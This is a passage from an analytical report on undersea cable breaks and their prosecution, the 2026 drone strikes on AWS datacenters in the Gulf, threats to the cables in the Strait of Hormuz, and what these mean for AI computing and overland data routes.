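| January and February 2025 | One off northern Taiwan and one to Taiwan's Penghu Islands | Little |
| September 2025 | Several in the Red Sea, including SMW4 and IMEWE | Slower cloud services |

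In the Baltic, CircleID's *Submarine Cable Resilience Faces Growing Threats From Aging Fleets and Concentrated Ownership* counts 11 disruptions from 2023 to October 2026, or about three a year, including damage to power cables and gas pipelines. ICPC says that a few cable faults a year are normal there, mostly because ships' anchors easily reach the shallow seabed, so this rate alone is not evidence of anything unusual. Determining whether any of the incidents were deliberate requires evidence about the individual ships.

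Service continued after most of the Baltic breaks because the countries around the sea have many other undersea and overland connections. According to ICPC, the two cuts in November 2024 did not interrupt service, and crews repaired both cables within two weeks. In January 2025 the anchor of a bulk carrier came loose in bad weather after the last of its three safety devices failed. The crew did not notice the anchor dragging because the autopilot corrected the ship's course.

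The Red Sea cuts of 2024 took much longer to repair. In March, one African operator said that approval alone could take up to eight weeks. Its repair was not complete until July, more than four months after the damage. Traffic between Europe and Asia moved to the remaining cables and to longer routes, as it did after the cuts of September 2025, which caused the cloud traffic delays described earlier.

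When the four West African cables failed in March 2024, operators moved traffic to other cables where they had capacity, including Google's newer Equiano cable. Countries without an alternative fared worst, and full repairs took weeks.

The Matsu Islands relied on their microwave link for about seven weeks after both cables failed in February 2023. CircleID counts 27 cuts to the two cables between 2018 and 2022, or almost three per cable each year, about eight times the world average. Four more major outages followed between 2023 and 2025. Taiwan's main island has far more cables, and when one of them failed in January 2025, the operator quickly moved the traffic to others.

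Tonga had a single international cable when a volcanic eruption cut it in January 2022. Nikolich and Gallo report that the country was isolated for five weeks. The cable linking its own islands took about 18 months to restore.

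## Sabotage: proof, law and deterrence

A cable broken by an anchor shows the same damage whether someone lowered the anchor on purpose or a worn brake released it, and the industry records both as anchor faults. To tell sabotage from an accident, investigators have to reconstruct what the ship did and what the people on board knew.

### How investigators infer intent

Most of the evidence has an innocent explanation as well as a guilty one:

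| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The ship's transponder track | Which ship crossed the cable as it failed, and whether it slowed down | Why it slowed down |
| A drag mark on the seabed | Where the anchor touched down and how far it traveled | Whether it fell or someone lowered it |
| The anchor gear | Whether the locks and winch worked | Whether a hidden fault came and went |
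| Radio calls and crew testimony | What the crew knew, and when | Whether they are telling the truth |

The officers of the *Eagle S*, a tanker that damaged five cables off Finland on December 25, 2024, said engine trouble and rough weather had slowed the ship, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

A court can still find intent, as it did in the case of the cargo ship *Fitburg*, which damaged two telecom cables between Finland and Estonia on December 31, 2025, while sailing from St. Petersburg to Israel. The ship had dragged its anchor chain, with part of the anchor attached, for about 130 km. In November 2026 the Helsinki District Court sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the bosun, who supervises the deck crew, to two years and ten months (gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026)). Both deny wrongdoing, and the captain will appeal.

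The court found that the anchor was up when the ship left St. Petersburg and that its lock worked. The drag mark began at the edge of Russian waters, so the anchor went down before the ship left them. The chain then crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline. The crew raised the anchor only after Finnish authorities told them it was down, and the ship dragged it for about two hours after the authorities' first call, as Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) reported. Prosecutors added that ice covered the winch and the device that holds the chain, so nobody could have used them for some time. An anchor falling out of control would also have made a loud noise and damaged the ship, but nobody noticed either, according to Perälä (2026), in *Olivatko Suomenlahden kaapelivauriot vahinko, tahallinen teko vai seurausta piilevästä teknisestä viasta?*.

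The prosecutors did not allege that the captain had ordered the anchor down or that the bosun had lowered it. The judges concluded that both men must have known it was down and let the voyage continue, and that they had aimed to do society as much harm as possible. The finding about knowledge is better supported than the finding about motive, and the conviction leaves open whether anyone ashore gave an order. Kimmo Nuotio, a criminal law professor at the University of Helsinki, noted in Demokraatti's *Professori Fitburg-laivan käräjöinnistä* (2026) that the judgment hardly discussed how the anchor had lost its flukes, the arms that dig into the seabed.

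Accidents are so much more common than sabotage that a suspicious detail proves little by itself. Suppose that 1 fault in 100 is deliberate, roughly the industry's upper estimate, and that investigators find something ten times as common in sabotage as in accidents. That finding raises the probability of sabotage from 1% to about 9%. It would have to be about a hundred times as common in sabotage to make sabotage as likely as an accident. A long drag mark is weak evidence of sabotage, since the tanker off Sicily dragged its anchor more than twice as far as the *Fitburg* without the crew noticing. Ignoring a radio warning for two hours is much harder to explain as an accident.

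### Two explanations for the Baltic breaks

Some officials and analysts see the cable breaks as a hostile campaign. In early 2025, after several breaks within a few months, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in Munich that his government did not believe in "random things suddenly happening quite often". *Toward Undersea Cable Resilience*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, makes the same argument on the grounds that the breaks cluster around places of political tension and that most of the ships involved have Russian or Chinese owners or registration. The article describes a *gray-zone* tactic, pressure kept below the level that would provoke a military response. Its strongest example is the Chinese ship *Yi Peng 3*, which dragged an anchor for a day and a half in November 2024.

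Other officials blame badly run ships. Martin (2026), in *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*, reported that officials from several countries on the North and Baltic seas were increasingly confident that the breaks were accidents and that the Kremlin had not directed them. Swedish prosecutors attributed the January 2025 break between Sweden and Latvia to weather, poor equipment and poor seamanship. Lawyers writing in Technology's Legal Edge (*The Difficulty of Bringing Criminal Cases for Submarine Cable Damage*, 2025) also thought negligence and bad maintenance more likely than sabotage in the *Eagle S* case.

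The ownership of the suspected ships is consistent with both sabotage and accident. Russia exports sanctioned oil on a "shadow fleet" of up to 1,000 old ships with obscure owners, and many of the suspected ships belong to this fleet. A state that wanted deniable sabotage could use such ships, but old, poorly maintained ships would also drop more anchors by accident. Some cases could be sabotage and others accidents. A crew might also notice a dragging anchor and sail on to avoid delay or trouble with its employer, which would be deliberate without being a Russian operation.

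The *Fitburg* verdict came after Martin's report and is the best evidence so far that some of the damage was intentional, but it does not establish a campaign. The 2022 sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines shows the risk of inferring the culprit from the political situation. Many people in the West first suspected Russia, but German prosecutors have indicted a former Ukrainian special forces officer. Ukraine denies any role.

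### Who can try a foreign crew

Where a cable breaks largely determines which state can prosecute. A coastal state's criminal law applies in its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. Beyond that, its exclusive economic zone (EEZ) extends to 200 nautical miles. The state controls fishing, oil and other resources there, but foreign ships may sail freely and are mainly subject to the law of their flag state, the country that registered them. More than half of all cable faults happen in the EEZ.

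The 1884 Convention for the Protection of Submarine Telegraph Cables, the first treaty on the subject, made it an offense to break a cable outside territorial waters, deliberately or through culpable negligence. It gave the courts of the ship's flag state the power to try the offense and allowed warships to demand documents proving a suspect ship's nationality. The treaty left states at war free to act as they wished.

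The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), signed in 1982, took a similar approach:

- *Article 113* requires every state to punish its own ships and people for damaging cables on the high seas.
- *Article 92* places ships on the high seas under the exclusive jurisdiction of their flag state.
- *Article 97* says that after a collision or other "incident of navigation", only the flag state or the accused person's home state may prosecute.
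- *Article 58* extends these rules to the EEZ, and *Article 59* says that states should settle unassigned questions there fairly, weighing the interests involved.

A flag state may have little interest in a cable on the other side of the world. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the *Eagle S* case because it regarded the anchor's fall as an incident of navigation, which left jurisdiction to the Cook Islands, where the ship was registered, or to Georgia and India, the officers' home countries. The court's *District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S* (2025) noted that prosecutors had not accused the officers of damaging the cables on purpose, only of knowing that the anchor was in poor repair. Henrik Ringbom, a professor of maritime law in Finland, said ships could now break cables without consequences "as long as you have a flag state that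 doesn't care".

The Helsinki Court of Appeal reversed the decision on August 27, 2026. According to a summary in the CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, the court reasoned that a crime takes place where its effects occur as well as where the offender acts, so Finland and the Cook Islands both had jurisdiction. It also reasoned that Article 92 does not specify whose law applies when an act on a ship causes harm inside another state, so that article did not exclude Finnish jurisdiction, and only Article 97 could.

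The case then depended on what counts as an "incident". The judges took the word to mean something unintended, comparable to a collision, and accepted that the anchor's fall could qualify. But after the first cable failed, Finnish authorities asked the crew about the anchors, and the crew falsely replied that both were up and secured. The ship then dragged its anchor for more than three hours and damaged four more cables. The judges did not consider this continued dragging an incident. Since the harm was mostly in Finland, they considered it reasonable under Article 59 to hold the trial there.

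A serious objection to this reading is that the drafters of an earlier treaty, whose rule Article 97 repeats, gave damage to a submarine cable as an example of an incident of navigation. The judges said this did not change their assessment. Their reading is consistent with the example, because Article 97 would still protect a crew that broke a cable without knowing it.

The three officers left Finland after the first ruling, so the revived case may never lead to a punishment. The owners of the damaged power cable are seeking about €105 million from them. According to Martin, the ruling can still be appealed to Finland's Supreme Court until October 26, 2026.

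Finland's jurisdiction in these cases now depends partly on intent. The judges in the *Fitburg* trial said they could hear the case because the crime was deliberate and its consequences occurred in Finland. So a prosecutor has to show that the crew knew what was happening, or the court may not be able to try them. Coast guards can help provide this evidence by calling a ship as soon as a cable fails. If the crew lies or sails on, a later claim that the damage was accidental is much weaker.

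Taiwan avoided the problem in 2025 because the damage occurred in its territorial sea. In February, the *Hong Tai 58*, a Chinese ship registered in Togo, cut a cable between Taiwan's main island and the Penghu Islands. Taiwan arrested the captain, and in June a court in Tainan sentenced him to three years in prison for intentional damage. Neither China nor Togo had a claim that could block the trial. The case sets no precedent for the EEZ, where most of the Baltic damage occurred.

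Flag-state jurisdiction can result in only minor penalties even when the flag state brings charges. The Hong Kong-registered *Newnew Polar Bear* damaged a gas pipeline and telecom cables between Finland and Estonia in October 2023. Investigators found a drag mark more than 80 km long and recovered the anchor. Hong Kong charged the captain with criminal damage but dropped the charge in November 2026, after prosecutors said they could not locate key witnesses. He was fined about $500 for lesser offenses, and the shipping company paid about $200 (Mok 2026, *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages*). Mok blames the law of the sea, but a Finnish court would not necessarily have done better, because the ship had left the Baltic before Finland could detain anyone.

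| Ship and date | Flag | State leading the case | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Newnew Polar Bear*, October 2023 | Hong Kong | Hong Kong | Damage charge dropped; small fines |
| *Yi Peng 3*, November 2024 | China | China, with European investigators on board | No trial |
| *Eagle S*, December 2024 | Cook Islands | Finland | Dismissed, then revived on appeal |
| Bulk carrier in the Baltic, January 2025 | Malta | Sweden | Prosecutors found an accident |
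| *Hong Tai 58*, February 2025 | Togo | Taiwan | Captain: 3 years |
| *Fitburg*, December 2025 | Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | Finland | Captain: 3.5 years; bosun: 2 years 10 months |

### Raising the penalties

Many national cable laws are old and carry small penalties. Finland's submarine cable act imposes only a fine, unless a more serious offense applies. Prosecutors in the *Fitburg* case therefore used the general law on sabotage, which Nuotio says Finnish courts had mostly applied to arson.

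In the United States, the Submarine Cable Act of 1888 sets maximum fines of $5,000 for breaking a cable deliberately and $500 for doing so through negligence. Deliberate offenders can also go to prison for up to two years. In *Deterring Cable Sabotage in the AI Era*, Frazier (2026) calls on Congress to raise the fines. New Zealand's penalty is about $150,000 whether or not the damage was intentional. In Singapore, a construction company faced a fine of $220,000 in 2022 for breaking several telecom cables.

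In November 2026, the United Kingdom proposed tougher penalties for sabotaging undersea cables, with prison sentences of up to 14 years. Industry figures warned that stronger rules alone would not prevent widespread disruption, according to Euronews' *Why the UK wants to jail undersea cable saboteurs* (2026). A long sentence also does little to deter a foreign captain outside British waters unless a British court can try him and police can arrest him.

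### The Russian exercise near Svalbard

The Baltic cases involve merchant ships that anyone can track. A navy could damage cables and leave far less evidence. MarineLink's *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026), a Reuters report from September, describes a Russian exercise near the Norwegian Arctic archipelago of Svalbard in spring 2026. Deep-sea submersibles from GUGI, the Russian defense ministry's undersea directorate, practiced deploying a new device that could disable cables without leaving evidence of who did it. Russia damaged no cables, and British, Norwegian and American forces tracked the vessels, confronted them and stopped them from finishing the exercise.

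The exercise is well supported, but the evidence for the device is much weaker. The claim about the device comes from two Western officials who spoke anonymously and would not explain how it works. Britain and Norway had announced in April that they had uncovered covert Russian activity in and near their waters, and Norway's defense minister, Tore Sandvik, confirmed a joint operation on the record. These statements do not mention the device, the location or the American role. Russia's defense ministry did not respond to Reuters, and the Kremlin denies sabotaging NATO countries. The officials' governments want Russia to believe that they can detect such operations, which gives them a reason to publicize this one.

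If the device exists, investigators would lack the kind of evidence that convicted the *Fitburg* crew, including a drag mark and the ship's public track. An unexplained break in deep water would still arouse suspicion, because fishing gear and anchors seldom reach such depths. The two cables linking Svalbard to the mainland lie as deep as 2,700 m. But even if investigators suspected a state, they would not know from that alone which one was responsible.

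### Whether deterrence can work

Frazier argues that an attack becomes less attractive as it gets more expensive, less likely to succeed or less damaging if it succeeds. The expected punishment, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it, also makes an attack less attractive. Investigators connected a ship to the damage in all five Baltic cases in the table, but only one has led to prison. If a captain had a one-in-five chance of serving three and a half years, the expected sentence would be about eight months.

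That estimate is crude because it includes cases that were probably accidents and leaves out time in custody. The *Newnew Polar Bear*'s captain was in detention from 2024, and the *Eagle S* officers could not leave Finland for about nine months. This is a real hardship for sailors, but it matters less to a government, which cannot be jailed and can recruit another crew.

If most of the damage is accidental, punishing negligence, such as sailing with a broken anchor lock, would be the useful deterrent. Finnish courts cannot easily do this in the EEZ, because Article 97 still reserves genuine accidents for the flag state. The Court of Appeal extended Finnish jurisdiction to crews that knowingly sail on, but not to owners who neglect their ships.

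NATO began a patrol and surveillance mission, Baltic Sentry, in January 2025. The UK also leads Nordic Warden, a system that uses AI to analyze ship movements and warn of risks to cables. *Toward Undersea Cable Resilience* says that patrols and shared data have proved effective in the Baltic, but the public record is too short to establish this. The next case in the table came 11 months after the break in late January 2025, but 13 months passed between the *Newnew Polar Bear* and *Yi Peng 3* cases, before the patrols began.

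Windward, a ship-tracking analysis company, counts ships that drift slowly near cables and pipelines. Security experts regard such drifting as possible preparation for sabotage. In 2025 Windward's count fell by 5% in the Baltic, to 526 ships, and rose by 52% in the North Sea, to 13,079. Ships also drift for ordinary reasons, such as waiting for a berth, so the figures do not measure intent.

The case for patrols is stronger if they are meant to limit damage. The Court of Appeal found that at least four of the five cables in the *Eagle S* case would have survived if the crew had stopped when the authorities called. Nuotio thinks the authorities learned from that case and stopped the *Fitburg* quickly. Stopping a ship early also prevents simultaneous breaks, which are the hardest to absorb.

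Frazier also proposes requiring sensors on cables that land in the United States and creating protection zones where ships may not anchor or fish. He suggests starting off northern Oregon, where at least eight Pacific cables run. He wants greater distances between cables so that one anchor cannot break several, but a zone is easiest to guard when its cables lie close together. He also argues that attackers will lose interest if traffic can move to other routes and repairs are quick. Users noticed almost nothing after the Baltic cuts of November 2024, yet more breaks followed. Redundancy may have limited the harm without deterring anyone, or the breaks may not have been attacks.

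Sabotage of undersea cables threatens people and companies that use models hosted abroad much more directly than it threatens the largest training runs, which stay on land fiber. Frazier's claim that the resilience of undersea cables sets the ceiling for American AI ambitions is therefore too strong for those runs. On land, the state that suffers the damage can also prosecute the person who caused it.

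A government can threaten retaliation based on secret intelligence, without the proof that a court needs. British and Norwegian officials took their findings about the Svalbard exercise to Moscow, hoping Russia would hesitate to use the device if it knew others had seen it. Germany responded to an attempted drone attack on Leipzig/Halle Airport in August 2026 by closing a Russian consulate and a cultural center. Such measures penalize Russia without risking war. But allies have to agree on who was responsible, and the governments around the Baltic have leaned toward accident as the explanation in most of the cable cases.

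Deniability matters less if a war has already begun. According to the Western officials, the Svalbard exercise simulated a conflict with NATO, and some American intelligence analysts worry that Russia may test the alliance's promise of mutual defense. Neither a captain's prison sentence nor a cable treaty that exempts states at war would do much to deter such a test. NATO would have to convince Russia that it could identify the attacker within days and that its members would respond together.

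## Datacenters and cables in the 2026 Gulf war

Iran openly attacked datacenters in 2026 and has repeatedly threatened the undersea cables nearby. The war began on February 28, when the United States and Israel struck Iran, and Iran retaliated against Gulf countries that host American forces. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the strikes on Amazon's datacenters and said they had attacked the company for supporting the American military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

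### The strikes on AWS

AWS had one region in Bahrain and another in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The UAE region has three availability zones, each made up of one or more datacenters. AWS keeps the zones physically separate so that each can stand in for the others.

At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, objects hit a building in one AWS zone in the UAE and started a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that firefighters cut off the building's power, including the generators. At first the spare zones worked as intended. AWS wrote in a March 1 notice, copied by the outage tracker IsDown (2026), that most services had shifted away from the damaged zone and were recovering.

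Within about a day, a second UAE zone was down. In Bahrain, errors began at 8:56 a.m. local time on March 2, according to the times in Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026). AWS then confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its buildings in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain, in a statement carried by Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The strikes caused structural damage and power loss, and water from the firefighting damaged some of the equipment.

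AWS first said that reconnecting the damaged zone would take several hours and, after the damage spread, that recovery would take "at least a day". Six and a half months later, it told customers that some of their data was gone:

| Date in 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 to 2 | Two of three zones down | One facility damaged |
| April | Still impaired | Second zone disrupted; whole region offline |
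| September 15 | Data held only in one zone lost for good; work continues on the other two | Data held only in this region lost for good |
| Next AWS update | "In the coming months" | Early 2027 |

*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) covers the September announcements. The whole Bahrain region went offline in April and AWS plans no update on it before 2027, so customers will probably be without it for at least eight months. The October 2025 software fault in Virginia disrupted far more of the world, but it lasted 14.5 hours and destroyed no buildings.

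### Why the spare zones did not help

Availability zones protect against accidents that happen separately. If each of three zones has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a given year, and the fires are independent, the chance of losing two zones in the same year is about 3 in a million. That calculation doesn't apply in a war, because an attacker who strikes one zone may well strike another.

The third UAE zone kept running in March but could not replace the other two. Some of its services suffered because they depended on the damaged zones, according to an AWS notice copied by Pingoru, another status tracker. There are two likely reasons why one healthy zone is not enough. If work was spread evenly, the surviving zone would need three times its usual capacity to take over everything, whereas if only one zone had failed, the other two would each need just 50% more. Many databases also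 keep a copy in each zone and accept a change only when a majority of copies have recorded it, so they stop accepting changes when only one of three copies is left, even if that copy is intact.

Customers in Bahrain who followed the standard advice to spread their systems across several zones could still lose their data. AWS said the damage there exceeded what even its multi-zone services could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). The database company MongoDB could not move its customers' Bahrain systems elsewhere or back them up (MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026)). Only a copy in another region would have helped, and AWS leaves customers to make one.

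Customers with such copies recovered quickly. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem restored its services within 48 hours, according to Inverarity (2026), in *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat*, and AWS says most customers have resumed work from other regions. But banks, hospitals and government agencies in the Gulf often have to keep their data inside the country, as Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Those that do could not legally move to a working region abroad and had to wait.

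An AI service would also need free chips elsewhere, which are harder to find than a copy of the weights. Justin Copie, who heads a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people do not realize how scarce AI computing has become.

### The cables in the Strait of Hormuz

TeleGeography counts six cables through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, and three more under construction, according to Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026). Other counts range from five to seven. The main ones are AAE-1, which runs from Southeast Asia to Europe; FALCON, which connects India and Sri Lanka to the Gulf and Egypt; and Gulf Bridge, which links all the Gulf countries, including Iran.

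Cable companies laid all of these cables on the Omani side of the strait because of long-standing problems with Iran, according to *Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin, 2026). This puts them close together. The law firm Steptoe writes that FALCON and Gulf Bridge also run through Iranian waters. Both accounts can be right if those two cables have branches to Iran, where two cables come ashore.

Iran's threats against the Gulf's undersea cables have become more specific since April, when it warned that they were a weak point of the region's digital economy. In May a military spokesman announced that Iran would charge fees for the cables. President Trump declared a June ceasefire over on July 10, while talks continued (The Straits Times' *Trump* (2026)). In October two senior Iranian security officials told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans to attack the cables if the United States and Israel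 struck again, and one said Iran would also try to prevent repairs (The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026)). A propaganda video depicted attacks on the cables, according to CircleID's *Iran Escalates Threats Against Gulf Undersea Internet Cables*.

The cables seem to have survived. Dawn's *The Hormuz digital chokepoint* (2026), a Reuters explainer, reported in late April that the war had not damaged them. The reports from October and early November describe plans and suspicious ships but no damaged cable.

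The ships' movements are weak evidence of a coming attack. Windward, a ship-tracking company, found that three tankers under American sanctions and a small Iranian fishing boat had slowed, circled or lingered over cables in the Gulf of Oman, just outside the strait. It said this fitted "the profile of mapping the cable routes", or of placing explosives. The four vessels also switched off their transponders at times, but sanctioned tankers often do this to hide their cargo, and two of the tankers were empty and may have been waiting for work. Windward argues that the four sailed normally until they reached the cables, and that other ships in the area behaved differently. This makes a coincidence less likely, but Windward's case would be stronger if it had compared the vessels with other sanctioned tankers.

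Iran also has reasons to threaten the cables without cutting them. Steptoe notes that Iran and its allies use undersea cables too, and that the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, earn money from cables that land there. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute thinks the threats are meant to make Gulf governments and American companies press Trump to avoid another war. If so, the threats would lose their value once Iran carried them out.

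### Testing the figures

Several widely repeated claims make the strait sound far more important to the world's internet than it is:

| Claim | What the better evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Nearly all internet traffic passes through Hormuz | Less than 1% of international bandwidth does |
| The Gulf is the main remaining data link between Europe and Asia | Europe-Asia cables run through the Red Sea, no closer than about 1,450 km to the strait |
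| 17% of global data passes through the southern Red Sea | About 3% of global international demand |
| Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar depend entirely on Hormuz cables | Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar also have land links, and Iraq is itself a land route out of Kuwait |

The first claim probably grew out of a true one, that undersea cables carry about 99% of intercontinental traffic worldwide. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, complained in *Regional Importance of the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) that media reports had overstated the strait's role, and cited TeleGeography's figure of less than 1%.

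The second claim comes from Windward. AAE-1 does connect Asia to Europe and is one of the Hormuz cables, but presumably only its branch to Qatar enters the Gulf, so a cut in the strait would leave its main line working.

Steptoe gives the 17% figure, which is well above the other published estimates of the Red Sea's share of global traffic, including the 6.5% from the model by Porcellacchia and colleagues. The Red Sea's 90% share of data between Europe and Asia is compatible with a 3% share of global traffic, because most international traffic flows between other regions. Steptoe also repeats an estimate that a one-day halt in service to India from damage in the strait could cost India's internet sector $920 million. Such a halt would require India to lose most of its foreign connections, and the strait carries too little traffic for that.

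Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar are still at risk. They have no coast outside the Gulf, so all their undersea cables to the rest of the world pass through the Strait of Hormuz. They could fall back on land links to Saudi Arabia, and Kuwait could also use links to Iraq. Saudi Arabia gets most of its bandwidth through the Red Sea. The UAE's cables mostly land at Fujairah, on the Gulf of Oman, so they avoid the strait but still cross the waters where Windward saw the ships.

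Mauldin warns that the land networks may be too small to take all the traffic from the undersea cables. Any shortage would come from a lack of equipment on the fibers or contracts with neighboring carriers, since a land cable can hold up to about 144 fiber pairs, several times as many as a new undersea cable. Chatbot text uses so little bandwidth that it would still get through if operators gave it priority. If each of 3 million people, roughly the population of Qatar, asked a model abroad 20 questions a day, the streamed answers would average about 1.2 Gbps.

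### Repairs and construction on hold

A cut in the Gulf would be slow to repair even if Iran did nothing to prevent it. The company responsible for repairs there, e-Marine, had five ships in March, and only one was inside the Gulf. If the strait stayed closed, that ship would have to handle every fault alone. The earlier example of five simultaneous cuts and one ship assumed peace, and the last cable still took 38 days to return to service. In a war, a repair ship has to stay still for days within range of attack and possibly near mines, and its insurer may refuse to cover it. After the Red Sea cuts of September 2025, crews needed five months to repair three of the four cables.

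In May, Windward said that Iran's planned fees had led Alcatel Submarine Networks, a large French cable company, to pause all repairs in the region, so new faults "could now become permanent". Alcatel had not responded to questions about this from The National, a UAE newspaper. Even if Windward is right about Alcatel, its conclusion goes too far, because e-Marine does the repairs in the Gulf.

The halt to construction is better documented. The war stopped work on the Gulf section of 2Africa, a cable around Africa whose owners include Meta. SeaMeWe-6, which was meant to avoid the Red Sea by crossing the Gulf to Bahrain and continuing overland through Saudi Arabia, also appears to be late. The chief executive of Ooredoo, a Qatari telecom company, said it could not get cable-laying ships through the strait for its Fibre in Gulf (FIG) system (Hancock, 2026, *The Gulf's AI boom*). Ooredoo is meanwhile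 buying the cable and building the land sections. The existing cables will have to carry the Gulf's growing traffic for longer than planned.

### A struck building and a cut cable

A damaged datacenter and a severed cable can both be out of service for months in a war zone, but the losses differ:

| | Struck datacenter | Cut cables |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Destroyed or without power | Still works |
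| Data stored there | May be lost for good | Intact, but hard to reach |
| Possible substitutes | Free chips in another region | Land links, other cables, satellites for text |
| Typical repair cost | Up to billions of dollars | $1 million to $3 million per fault |
| What the site can still do | Nothing | Train models, serve local users |

Stargate UAE, the largest AI project in the Gulf, is expected to cost $30 billion for 1 gigawatt, so 200 megawatts would cost roughly $6 billion. A few drones could destroy much of that, while repairing five cables would cost at most about $15 million at peacetime prices.

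The owner of an isolated datacenter can also switch it to other work. A training run that fits inside one campus doesn't need to exchange data with other sites at every step, and local users can still get answers if the logins and management systems work without a connection abroad. Foreign customers would have to go elsewhere, and the owner would lose the revenue from them until the link returned, but the chips would be wasted only if nobody nearby had a use for them.

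### What the war has changed for AI campuses

Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar together aim for 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing. The UAE–US AI Campus, a 5-gigawatt project led by the Emirati company G42, accounts for at least half of that. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, which Iran's armed forces named as a possible target in an April video. Six people familiar with the campus plans told Reuters that the UAE was revising them. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), most of the project will probably move from a single 26-square-kilometer campus to several sites around the country, with air defenses and some buildings underground. The first phase is expected to continue where it is, with added protection.

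G42 said the work was going as planned, and construction has not stopped. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported in December that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, were complete. So far, then, the war has changed the project's design more than its pace.

Spreading the campus out makes it harder to destroy but more dependent on fiber. Distance would hardly matter in such a small country, because a signal crosses 200 km in 1 millisecond. Bandwidth would matter if the sites trained one model together. The gradient of a model the size of Kimi K3 is about 45 terabits, which takes almost half a second to cross a 100 Tbps link. The operator would need many fibers between the sites, in separate trenches. Answering requests would not require these extra fibers. Larry Ellison of Oracle, one of the American partners, has described the first phase as a way to give Emirati agencies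 and companies access to the best models, which suggests that much of its work will be answering requests.

Selling that computing abroad takes less bandwidth than the size of the datacenters suggests. If each kilowatt produces 500 tokens a second, the 200 megawatts now complete would produce 100 million tokens a second. Streaming them as text would take about 350 Gbps, less than half the capacity of one modern wavelength. All 5 gigawatts would need about 9 Tbps, less than a single fiber pair can carry. Steptoe argues that reliable exports depend completely on the Gulf's undersea cables, but for text alone a few land routes would be enough. Agents, images and video would need much more bandwidth, and foreign companies would also have to believe that the connection will last.

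### Routes over land

Gulf companies are now financing several routes that avoid at least one of the two dangerous straits, Hormuz and the Bab al-Mandeb at the southern end of the Red Sea:

| Project | Route | Cost | Expected timing | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SilkLink | Saudi Arabia through Syria to the Mediterranean | $800 million | First phase within 18 to 24 months of February 2026 | Syria |
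| WorldLink | UAE by sea to Iraq, then overland to Turkey | $700 million | In phases over five years | The Gulf, Iraq |
| FIG | Oman by sea to Iraq, then overland to Turkey | Over $500 million | Late 2027 | Hormuz, Iraq |
| SONIC | Jeddah through Riyadh to Oman | Not announced | Early 2027 | Northern Red Sea and Egypt, for traffic to Europe |

The dates and most of the costs are from Hancock. The three projects with known costs total about $2 billion, less than 7% of the price of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt, so cost is unlikely to hold them back. Microsoft separately plans to spend more than $400 million on cables and land links in the Middle East by 2030.

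Only SilkLink and SONIC avoid the Gulf. FIG, the largest, is planned to carry up to 720 Tbps, but the ships laying it cannot yet reach part of the route. Steptoe writes that WorldLink will also cross the strait. Both would give Europe and Asia an alternative to the Red Sea, but Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain would still depend on the same waters.

SONIC could be the first to help. It would carry data between the datacenters in Riyadh and Oman's coast, which lies outside the strait. Land links already connect Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait to Saudi Arabia. SilkLink would add a route to Europe that avoids Egypt, but it revives an older route that the Syrian civil war severed.

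## How states use control over cables

A state can gain power from cables without damaging them. If it has legal authority over the companies that own them, or over the places where they land, it can copy the data that passes through, turn away particular users or decide which new cables to allow.

### Watching and denying

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers gain most by joining where many others already are. A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the *panopticon effect* after a prison design in which one guard can observe every inmate. The state can also limit or penalize other countries' use of the hub, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) stresses that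 states do this to gain an advantage in bargaining.

Both powers require physical access to the hub or legal jurisdiction over it, and domestic laws and agencies that can use that access or jurisdiction. Watching is usually easier because an intelligence agency can do it in secret, with the help of a few companies and without asking allies. To deny access, a government needs a law that forces companies to turn customers away. If other states control some of the hubs, they have to deny access too, or the excluded users will switch to their hubs.

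The United States has used its power over financial networks both to gather information and to cut off access. Banks arrange international payments through SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, which kept a copy of its records in Virginia. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury ordered SWIFT to hand over data on payments. In 2012, under American pressure, the European Union banned SWIFT from serving listed Iranian banks. Iran made reconnecting them one of its main demands in the nuclear talks that followed.

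Farrell and Newman found that the United States used the internet extensively for surveillance but almost never to deny other countries access. The US National Security Agency (NSA) collected data from technology companies, exchange buildings and landing stations. Its former director Michael Hayden called this "a home game for us". No American institution could make internet companies cut other countries off, and several administrations thought that an open internet served American interests.

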